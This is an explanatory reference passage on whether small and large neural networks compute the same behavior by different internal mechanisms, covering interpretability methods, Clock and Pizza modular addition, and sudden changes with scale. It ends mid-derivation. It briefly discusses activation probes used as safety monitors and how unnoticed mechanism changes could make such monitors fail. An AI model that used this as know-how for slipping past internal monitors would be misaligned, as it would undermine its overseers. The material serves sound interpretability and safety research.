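# Do neural networks of different sizes produce the same behavior by different internal mechanisms?

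## The question and the ideas it rests on

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come in many sizes, and on simple tasks a small one often gives the same answers as a large one. One such task is to continue the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the sensible next word, "Mary". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models, a family that the research group EleutherAI released for scientific study, on sentences like this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. By the end of training, a Pythia model with 160 million adjustable numbers and one with 12 billion did about equally well.

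The two models could have reached "Mary" in different ways. One procedure is to copy the name that occurs only once, and another is to copy whichever name came second. Both give "Mary" here, but if the sentence began "When Mary and John went to the store", the second-name rule would wrongly give "John", so a more varied test would distinguish them. Other procedures would give the same answer on every such sentence. For example, one network might count how often each name occurs and pick the rarer one, while another starts with both names equally probable and then lowers the probability of the repeated one. Only inspecting the computation inside the networks would tell these two apart.

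*Behavior* means what a network outputs for given inputs, including any scores computed from those outputs. *Mechanism* means the internal computation that produces a behavior, described at a stated level of detail. The counting network and the lowering network share a mechanism if it is described loosely, as "rule out the repeated name", but not if it is described step by step. The question is whether networks that differ in *scale*, meaning size, and share a behavior also share the mechanism behind it.

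### What is inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer before by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The weights make up most of the network's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that researchers count to measure its size. The numbers that flow through the layers are its *activations*, which change with every input even though the parameters stay fixed after training.

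Training starts from random parameters. An algorithm feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces this error, called the *training loss*. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text.

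The loss scores a network's outputs but does not specify how the network computes them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer these computations, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design only the training process and that the resulting parameters implement algorithms nobody wrote. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

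Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text, called the *residual stream*, and its components read from that list and add their results back to it. The two main kinds of component are *attention heads* and *MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks*. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. It computes a weight for each earlier position, then copies in a mixture of their information according to those weights. An MLP block is a small stack of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Research on Pythia describes two kinds of attention head involved in the John and Mary task. "Name mover" heads put their weight on the correct name and copy it toward the output, and "copy suppression" heads lower the probability of a name that has already appeared too often.

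A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally. A single neuron can respond to more than one property, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper therefore defines features as directions. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each neuron in a layer, and the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the feature is present. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero.

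A *circuit* is a small set of a network's components and connections that suffices to reproduce a given behavior. To check a proposed circuit, researchers leave it running normally and feed everything outside it with activations from a different input. In the John and Mary case the other input is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which calls for "John". If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit is *faithful*. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, use a standard measure of this:

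$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is a score on the task, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit disrupted, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything disrupted. Suppose the whole model scores "Mary" 3 points above "John", and 3 points below when every component carries the wrong information. A circuit that keeps "Mary" 1.8 points ahead has a faithfulness of (1.8 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 0.8. In their Pythia work, Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. Such circuits often contain less than 5 percent of a model's connections.

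### How researchers look inside

The crudest method is *ablation*, which disables a component to see how much a behavior depends on it. Researchers can set the component's output to zero, or replace it with its average or its value on a randomly chosen input. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports several checks side by side because changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, since other parts of the network sometimes take over its function.

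*Activation patching* is more precise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original sentence, and the researcher records the activations. The corrupt run uses the altered sentence, in which Mary does the giving. In the patched run, the researcher copies one component's activation from either run into the other and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If a corrupt activation destroys the clean run's preference for "Mary", the component was necessary for it. If a clean activation restores "Mary" in the corrupt run, the component was sufficient. A component can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

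A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is true. Probes need little compute, so they are attractive as monitors, but they detect only correlation. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the network's output. A successful probe therefore suggests a hypothesis about the mechanism, which researchers then have to test with ablation or patching.

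### Three axes of change

A mechanism can differ between training stages of one model, between models of different sizes, or between product generations. Treating these three comparisons as one causes much confusion.

Training time is the easiest axis to study. Researchers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as it learns; each Pythia model comes with 154. Because every checkpoint belongs to the same network, researchers can identify when in training one computation replaces another in producing the same behavior.

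Comparisons across sizes use models that share a design, training data and training procedure but differ in their number of parameters. Each model is trained separately from its own random starting values, so the 12-billion-parameter model did not develop from the 160-million-parameter one. "Replacement" across sizes therefore means that training tends to produce one computation below some size and a different one above it. A *mechanistic discontinuity* is a replacement of this kind between neighboring sizes or training stages, as opposed to a gradual strengthening or weakening of one mechanism.

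A company's new model usually differs from its predecessor in data and training method, and often in architecture, as well as in size, so even a clear difference in mechanism would not reveal its cause. According to *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), the design of a model's attention component predicts the layout of its circuits more reliably than the model's size does, so a careless comparison can attribute the effects of design to size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) warns that if the differences between models of about a billion parameters from different makers persist in the largest models, circuits found in Meta's Llama 3 would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4.

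Most experiments study how mechanisms change during training, because one run yields many checkpoints, whereas each new model size needs its own run and searching for circuits takes more compute as models grow. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit search because of the compute required, and Shao and colleagues note that most direct searches have been limited to models with around 8 billion parameters or fewer. The worry, however, is about changes across model sizes and product generations, because safety researchers study the models they have and apply the lessons to larger and later ones. A clean switch of mechanism during the training of a tiny network proves that ordinary training can produce such switches, but not that adding parameters does.

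### The argument for worry

The worry rests on four premises.

1. Networks that behave alike can compute differently.
2. As models grow, a new mechanism sometimes replaces the old one behind a behavior.
3. Ordinary outward measures need not show the replacement.
4. Lessons for making models safe often depend on the mechanism.

Conclusion: such lessons can stop holding without warning.

Few researchers would dispute that networks with the same behavior can compute it differently. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show two networks that draw the same picture but are organized very differently inside, and *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) adds that networks with the same accuracy need not have the same internal representations. These results establish only that such differences are possible. The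 two picture-drawing networks came from quite different search procedures, and models from one family, trained alike, may differ much less. Most of the dispute is therefore about what happens as networks grow.

Outward measures such as average loss can miss a change in mechanism. Suppose a behavior concerns one token in 10,000, and the probability the model gives the right token there falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The average loss rises by about 0.0004, too little for anyone to notice. And if the new mechanism gives the same outputs as the old one on everything in the test, no score computed from those outputs can change, however finely anyone breaks it down.

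Some safety lessons depend on a model's internal mechanism more than others. A probe that flags false statements depends on it almost entirely, because the probe uses particular directions in a particular model's activations, while a rule that a model may not send email without a person's approval hardly depends on it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, includes both kinds of measure, with monitors that may analyze internal activations and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Training methods fall somewhere between. A correction that works because of how an unwanted behavior arises in a small model may only hide the behavior in a larger model where it arises differently.

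Developers count on lessons from one model carrying over to the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, though it also calls insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive". Shah and colleagues rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities will not jump when inputs such as computing power grow gradually. Alignment researchers disagree about that assumption, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. But the assumption is about capabilities, so it could be correct even if the mechanisms behind them changed. Gradual testing would then catch new abilities but miss the change in how old ones work.

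Three of the argument's premises hold only "sometimes" or "often", but the conclusion needs them to hold together in a single case, where a replacement affects a behavior relevant to safety, goes unnoticed, and undermines a lesson that someone is relying on. The argument shows that such a case is possible, but how likely it is depends on how often these conditions coincide. "Without warning" means without warning from outward measures, since a researcher who compared the insides of both models might see the change coming.

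### The case for small models as guides

The rival view is that networks of different sizes converge on the same mechanisms, so a small model is a good guide to a large one. Olah and colleagues called this idea universality and speculated that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." There is a good reason to expect something like this. Models of different sizes train on the same text under the same loss, so if one computation is the most efficient way to use some regularity in that text, training should tend to find it at every size. Vision researchers have long accepted one such case, in which image networks reliably learn the same kind of edge filter in their first layer.

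Models in the same family should be even more similar, because they share an architecture, a training pipeline and a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). *CritICL* (2026) offers these shared features as a plausible reason why small and large models in a family fail in similar ways.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) add an argument from simplicity in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. When many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, they reason, the simplest explanation is that the mechanisms are the same. A different mechanism in the larger models could also produce smooth measurements, but to stay hidden across many of them it would have to reproduce the old mechanism's errors as well as its successes. Each further measurement that continues smoothly makes that coincidence less plausible. The argument is weaker on easy tasks, where two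 quite different mechanisms can both be nearly perfect, leaving hardly any errors to compare.

The rival picture also allows the parts to change. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the procedure behind a task tends to persist across sizes even when different attention heads carry it out, and that circuits from small models can therefore inform work on larger ones. Unlike a finding about the procedure, a finding about one particular head would not transfer even between two models of equal size with different random starting weights. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that circuits that look different can compute the same thing, which is one reason the criteria for sameness need care. Some apparent evidence that one mechanism replaces another may come from the method used to search for circuits.

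Biologists similarly study fruit flies to learn about animals in general. Sharkey and colleagues recommend well-chosen "model organisms" for neural networks too, but caution that toy models can encourage methods that fail in realistic settings. Shao and colleagues use small models as a source of hints about larger ones, and find that the hints get worse as the gap in size widens. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year". They also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and researchers must relearn others.

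## What it means for two networks to use the same mechanism

The case for using small models as guides to large ones assumes that the two can share a mechanism, which could mean several things. Philosophers and cognitive scientists worked on a version of this problem long before large language models existed, because they wanted to know when a program that behaves like a person also thinks like one.

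### Levels of comparison

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. Up to that length, it replies as sensibly as a person. The list would be too long for anyone to build the machine, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle. He concluded that a system's behavior is not enough to determine whether it is intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system arrives at its replies.

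The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two kinds of equivalence in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, meaning they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Block's machine is at best weakly equivalent to a human speaker.

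In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of a system: the problem it solves (computational), its representation and algorithm (algorithmic), and its physical machinery (implementational). A cash register and a child with a pencil both add, but they may write numbers differently and follow different steps, and they are made of different materials.

For neural networks, it helps to split Marr's middle level in two, because researchers often measure a network's representations without knowing its algorithm. Two networks can then match in four ways. They can have the same input-output function. They can follow the same algorithm, the steps from input to output. They can use the same representation, the form in which they hold information between steps. And they can rely on the same components, the neurons and attention heads that carry out those steps.

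The comparison is trivial at both ends of this range. If having the same mechanism means computing the same input-output function, then networks that behave identically have the same mechanism by definition. If it means having the same components, then a layer of 512 neurons can never match a layer of 1,024, and every increase in size changes the mechanism. The question is empirical only at the levels in between, where the answer can depend on how closely researchers look.

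### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition shows this well. It works like a clock, where the count starts again after a fixed number $p$, so with $p = 12$ the sum 9 + 5 is 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on it with $p = 59$. There are only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test them all, and any two networks that get every sum right give the same answer to every input. Networks often learn the task by grokking, a late jump from memorized answers to general ones, but this section is about what they compute once they have learned it.

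The networks in question turn each number into an angle. The number $a$ becomes a point on a circle,

$$\mathbf{E}_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where $k$ is a whole number that training settles on. It fixes how far around the circle one step goes. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$ a step is 30 degrees, as on an ordinary clock. Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms that start from these points.

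The *Clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a trained transformer, adds the two angles. It does so by multiplying coordinates, using the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

A transformer can multiply because an attention head computes a weight from one input and uses it to scale information from another. The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score, or *logit*, by comparing the new point with the point for $c$. The logit is $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

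For 9 + 5 with $p = 12$, 9 is at 270 degrees, the point (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, the point (−0.87, 0.5). The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The logit for 2 is 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, directly opposite 2 on the circle, gets −1.

The *Pizza* algorithm never multiplies the two inputs. It averages their points, and the average lands inside the circle:

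$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

This midpoint has the wrong angle, since it points to half the sum, so the network has to double it. The doubled version gives the logit

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

For 9 + 5 the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210 degrees, halfway between the center and the circle. Twice 210 is 420, which is 60 degrees after a full turn, so the answer is again 2. The logits are half as large as before, 0.5 for 2 and 0.43 for 1 and 3, because 9 and 5 are four hours apart and the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ is 0.5. The sum 1 + 1 also makes 2, but its midpoint is on the opposite side of the center, at 30 degrees. All the pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to identify that line, which in practice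 means a pair of opposite slices. The name comes from these slices.

A network can approximately double an angle using absolute values instead of multiplication, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values, since $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. A second copy of the formula, turned by 45 degrees, gives the other coordinate. For 9 + 5, the resulting point is at about 63 degrees instead of 60, which is close enough that the answer is still 2.

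Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how trained Pizza networks use hundreds of neurons to double the midpoint's angle. Each neuron responds most when the midpoint lies near some angle $\phi$, and raises the logits of answers near the angle $2\phi$. Because the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, the sum of their contributions approximates the area under a curve, as a sum of thin rectangles does. That area is proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$.

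Unlike Clock, Pizza fails when two numbers sit opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the center, so every logit is zero and the network can't distinguish the right answer from the others. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

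### A boundary that moves with width

To find out which networks end up with which algorithm, Zhong and colleagues added a setting to the transformer called the attention rate. At 1, attention heads work normally. At 0, they give every position the same weight, so they can only add information and cannot multiply it. Values in between mix the two.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify hundreds of trained networks automatically. The first is how similarly the logits respond to the same small change in each of the two input points. In Pizza the responses are identical, because only the sum of the points matters. A typical Pizza network scored 99 percent and a typical Clock network 33 percent. The other measure is how much the logit of the correct answer depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$, as it does in Pizza because of the extra factor.

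The networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point as the attention rate rose, and that point depended on width, the number of entries in the residual stream at each position. For widths from 32 to 512, the boundary was an almost straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to use Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because wider networks have more capable neurons, while an attention weight is a single number at any width.

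So at a fixed attention rate near the boundary, making the network wider replaces Clock with Pizza, while accuracy stays at 100 percent. Described this way, the change is a mechanistic discontinuity across sizes that accuracy does not reveal. A more detailed output measure could reveal it, because the two algorithms give the same answers but different logits, and the measure of distance dependence uses only logits.

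The line between the two regions is approximate, because it comes from a statistical fit to networks that Zhong and colleagues had sorted with cut-off values. They think some networks near the line are hybrids, with some circles running Clock and others Pizza. The plots also leave out networks that did not arrange the numbers in circles. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that solved the task were circular, and among networks with two to four layers the share was about 6 to 12 percent. The rest were probably using neither algorithm.

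When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of a Pizza network, the Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variation and the Pizza formula 86 percent. The network's main computation did follow Pizza, but most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency $k$. This smaller signal is strongest on pairs that are nearly opposite, where Pizza is weakest, so the network's overall outputs are close to Clock's.

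### One algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025 with overlapping author teams argue that Clock and Pizza differ much less than they seemed to. The earlier one, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues), defines a network's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, whereas Zhong and colleagues had used the word for what happens on a single circle.

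The strategy they propose resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13, though many numbers meet one of those conditions. A network cannot use exact remainders for 59, which is prime, but circles with different values of $k$ can play approximately the same role, because only the right answer scores high on every circle. Two of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had $k = 17$ and $k = 3$. On the first, the number 7 steps away from the right answer lands next to it and scores almost the same (0.99 against 1, leaving aside the Pizza factor), but on the second it scores −0.62.

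McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and they observed this growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain stacks of neurons. When they replaced the neurons with fitted sine waves, the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings.

This contradicts Zhong and colleagues less than it might seem. McCracken and colleagues accept that "very different" Pizza and Clock circuits can carry out the shared strategy, much as two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing their data differently. In an appendix, they place the strategy at Marr's computational level, so two networks can share it and still differ at his algorithmic level.

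The broader a description is, the less it rules out. McCracken and colleagues point out that any neuron with a wave-like response satisfies their theorem about which inputs activate it, so their argument depends mainly on the measurements showing that the neurons are wave-like. They also found that a network with a single layer of neurons that receives the numbers directly learns about $p/2$ different frequencies, while a network that has another layer, or that learns its own points for the numbers, learns only a handful. They do not know why. The same strategy can therefore hold for every architecture they tried even though the features change sharply when a network gets deeper.

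The later paper makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the circuits themselves are nearly alike. They look at the sums that the first layer of neurons computes before negative values become zero. On a circle with a given $w$, the sum in each neuron is close to

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R),$$

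where the shifts $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ belong to the neuron. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, all these sums depend on just two quantities, $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$. Plotted for every pair of inputs, they fill a disc, which is the pizza. If the shifts are independent, the sums depend on four quantities, the sine and cosine of each input separately. These form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one angle for $a$ and one for $b$.

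The disc is a linear projection of the torus. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together turns the torus's four quantities into the disc's two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore count both as members of one family. More surprisingly, they found the disc in Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network as well as in the Pizza network, with two directions accounting for more than 99 percent of the variation in each. They found the torus in a different design, which has no attention and receives the two points side by side. Over hundreds of training runs, networks with normal attention were very similar to those with constant attention, and they conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, "does not occur naturally in practice."

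This goes somewhat further than the measurements support. The differences between the two kinds of attention network are small on the new measures but still statistically significant, and on Zhong and colleagues' measure of symmetry between the inputs, the paper's own appendix rates the difference as very strong. A few neurons in the networks with normal attention also contain a term that multiplies the two inputs. Projection also loses information, since you can't recover two cosines from their sum. The disc networks respond weakly to pairs that are far apart, while the torus network responds about equally to all pairs. Whether a shape and its projection count as the same representation is partly a matter of definition.

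So whether there is a discontinuity can depend on the level of description. Widening a network across Zhong and colleagues' boundary changes the algorithm it uses on each circle but not the strategy of the whole network. In the first layer, it causes at most a modest shift in how closely the neurons' two angles line up. All three descriptions could be accurate, so a claim that a mechanism did or did not change with size means little unless the level is specified.

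### The same picture from different networks

Clock and Pizza looked different but turned out to have a lot in common. By contrast, Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture but are very different inside.

Kumar and colleagues studied two networks that draw effectively identical skulls. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from 15 images. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so the picture shows the network's entire behavior. The researchers used *gradient descent*, the standard training method, to train the other network, which had the same layers but started from new random weights, to reproduce the skull.

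In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the face do not become symmetric until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues also changed single weights. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, while in the trained network, changing a weight just distorts the image. They call the trained network's organization a *fractured entangled representation*, fractured because the network encodes one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large language models too.

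Their evidence about language models is thinner. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time, as though it had separate procedures for the two kinds of object. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that the larger model could do this either by merging its procedures into one or by keeping them separate and covering more cases.

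Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained skull network was just as orderly along directions other than individual neurons. They recombined the neurons into other directions and changed many weights at once in random combinations. The evolved network still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained one did not. A single picture may also be too little data to learn from. They accept that a network trained on many skulls might discover symmetry, but they had not run that experiment.

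Later work casts doubt on how much of the disorder comes from gradient descent itself. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom helped propose the original hypothesis, trained a helper network to reconstruct the main network's activations and rewarded the main network for being easy to reconstruct. The main network drew a nearly identical butterfly, and its neurons were visibly more regular. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that good organization might require a search without a fixed goal, like Picbreeder's, but this result suggests that it does not. Such a search does not guarantee good organization either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human visitors. The skull network it produced was much less fractured than the trained one but had no neat controls for the mouth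 or eyes.

An independent study by Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that depth matters. They scored each network by the fraction of its weights that they could change slightly while the picture still looked like, say, a skull, as judged by an AI model. After they pruned away redundant neurons, gradient descent did reach partly orderly solutions, but the score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly when they added or removed layers. If that held more widely, a modest change in size could reorganize a network's insides, though this setting is very different from language models. Better optimizers also produced both a lower training loss and a higher score, so the orderly and disorderly networks were not perfectly matched in behavior.

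### A working criterion

The internal organization of two networks matters even if they give the same output for every input, because people modify networks, train them further and use them on inputs that nobody tested. This answers the most basic objection to the skull experiment, which is that only the outputs should matter.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), who helped propose the original hypothesis, compared networks by training them further. They began with a simpler function, $y = |x|$. They built one network by hand that computes it as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, so that one structure serves both sides, and trained others to fit the same function by gradient descent. Then they retrained every network on positive values of $x$ only, toward a shallower slope and back, twenty times. On negative values, which were not used in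 the retraining, the hand-built network barely got worse, while the others deteriorated much faster. The same happened with the skulls. After thirty rounds of retraining on one part of the picture, the evolved network still drew the rest of the face, but the trained network's face had decayed.

The advantage had limits that fit their explanation. When the retraining aimed at something the orderly network's structure could not accommodate, such as a sawtooth wave or an X painted on one side of the skull, the orderly network forgot badly too. Most of the new skull targets came from changing a weight in the evolved network, which could have favored it, so Lehman and Stanley got other targets from an image-editing model. The evolved network still forgot less, although not every target of this kind worked equally well. They also added spare neurons to the evolved networks, with connections so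 weak that the pictures did not change. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot. These networks differed in size but began with the same behavior and essentially the same computation, yet further training affected them differently.

This suggests a working criterion for the rest of this reference: *two mechanisms differ in a way that matters if some intervention or new input makes the networks that use them behave differently.* An intervention is any deliberate change to a network, such as ablation, activation patching, an altered weight or further training. A new input is one outside the set on which the two networks were known to agree. For example, Block's machine fails on any conversation longer than those on its list, and the rule "copy whichever name came second" fails when the names swap places. If two networks agree on every input, only an intervention can distinguish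 their mechanisms.

Clock and Pizza are such a case, because there are no new sums to try. Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in each of their two example networks. The Pizza network failed completely at certain distances between $a$ and $b$, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. With three circles left, the Pizza network got 91 percent of the sums right and the Clock network got all of them. By the criterion these two networks differ, even though Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same disc in both. The difference is fairly small and would matter to someone who wanted to prune the networks, but not to someone who only wanted correct sums.

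Without some restriction on the intervention, the criterion would be too easy to meet. Neuron numbering is arbitrary, so switching off neuron 12 will affect any two separately trained networks differently. The intervention therefore has to make sense for both networks at the level of description in use, as "keep one circle" and "retrain on half the inputs" do. Which interventions are worth trying also depends on the purpose. A change in representation matters for a probe even if the algorithm is the same, while someone correcting a network by further training needs to know whether the correction spreads to cases the training left out.

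Under this criterion, one test that finds a difference is enough to show that two mechanisms differ, but if no test has found one, a later test still might. Circuits that look different sometimes turn out to be interchangeable, so a difference in appearance is not enough to show that their mechanisms differ.

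## How many sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve

If a small network and a large one use different mechanisms, the change between them may have been sudden or gradual. In mathematics, a curve is discontinuous if it jumps at some point no matter how closely one looks, but researchers cannot examine model size that closely. The Pythia family, for example, has models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters but none in between, so any change within that gap looks like a jump.

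Whether a change looks sudden depends on how closely researchers sample network sizes or training checkpoints. If several samples fall partway through the change, it is steep but gradual. If one sample shows the old mechanism and the next shows the new one, the change is a jump at that spacing, though a few more samples might show a slope. The best evidence of a discontinuity is therefore a change that still falls between two neighboring samples after researchers have added more around it. Sometimes they can't add more, because the number of layers, for example, must be a whole number.

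Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, ran into this limit with BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. In their own training runs, a certain kind of attention head appeared abruptly. In five runs that other researchers had published, the checkpoints were too far apart to time the change, and showed only that it came within the first 20,000 steps. To locate such changes, Chen and colleagues looked for the point where a curve $f$ bends most sharply:

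$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\ [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

Here $t$ is the training step and $\Delta$ is the distance from $t$ to the checkpoint on either side, for example 5,000 steps. The formula finds the $t$ where the slope increases the most. It returns an answer for gentle curves too, so someone has to judge whether the bend is sharp enough to count as a jump.

It also matters whether a jump is in a network's mechanism, its behavior, or a score. A jump in mechanism is one computation replacing another. A jump in behavior is a steep change in the network's outputs, such as the probability it gives to the right answer. A jump in a score is a steep change in a number that a researcher calculates from those outputs. Each can happen without the others. For example, widening a network past the boundary between Clock and Pizza changes its computation on each circle,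 but all its answers stay right.

### Jumps that come from the score

Suppose four successive model sizes write out a ten-digit number, getting each digit right with probability 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98. The loss per digit falls steadily, from 0.69 to 0.36, 0.11 and 0.02. If the score counts only answers with all ten digits right, and errors on different digits are independent, the four models score 0.1, 2.8, 35 and 82 percent. The third model seems to have an ability that the second lacked, although accuracy per digit rose by the same amount between them as between the first and second.

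*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. Let $Z_s$ be a continuous score for a model of size $s$, and let $\tau$ be the pass mark. A pass-or-fail benchmark reports

$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau),$$

which can shoot up as $Z_s$ drifts slowly past $\tau$.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this effect explains many of the "emergent" abilities that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly in large language models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that continuous metrics produce "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance."

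Schaeffer and colleagues were right about some of the cases. But Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that, by Schaeffer's count, 8 percent of the most abrupt tasks in a large benchmark collection stayed abrupt. Chen and colleagues replaced their accuracy scores with continuous ones, such as the relative probability of the grammatical sentence in a pair, and the abrupt changes remained. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments by Gu and colleagues in which a sharp transition between model sizes appeared in the loss on held-out text, which has no pass mark.

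It is good practice to check a reported jump against a continuous measure. But the usual one, average loss, can hide jumps, because it can fall smoothly even if the losses on many single tokens fall in steps.

### Skills learned whole

The best-known theory of how this could happen comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain how average loss can fall with model size along a smooth power law when particular abilities sometimes arrive suddenly. They assume that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. They also assume that networks learn the quanta in order of usefulness, so a larger network gets further down the list, and that the $k$-th quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(a+1)}$,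 where $a$ is some positive number.

The power law for the loss follows. Suppose every missing quantum adds the same amount of loss each time the text calls for it. After a network has learned the first $n$ quanta, its remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

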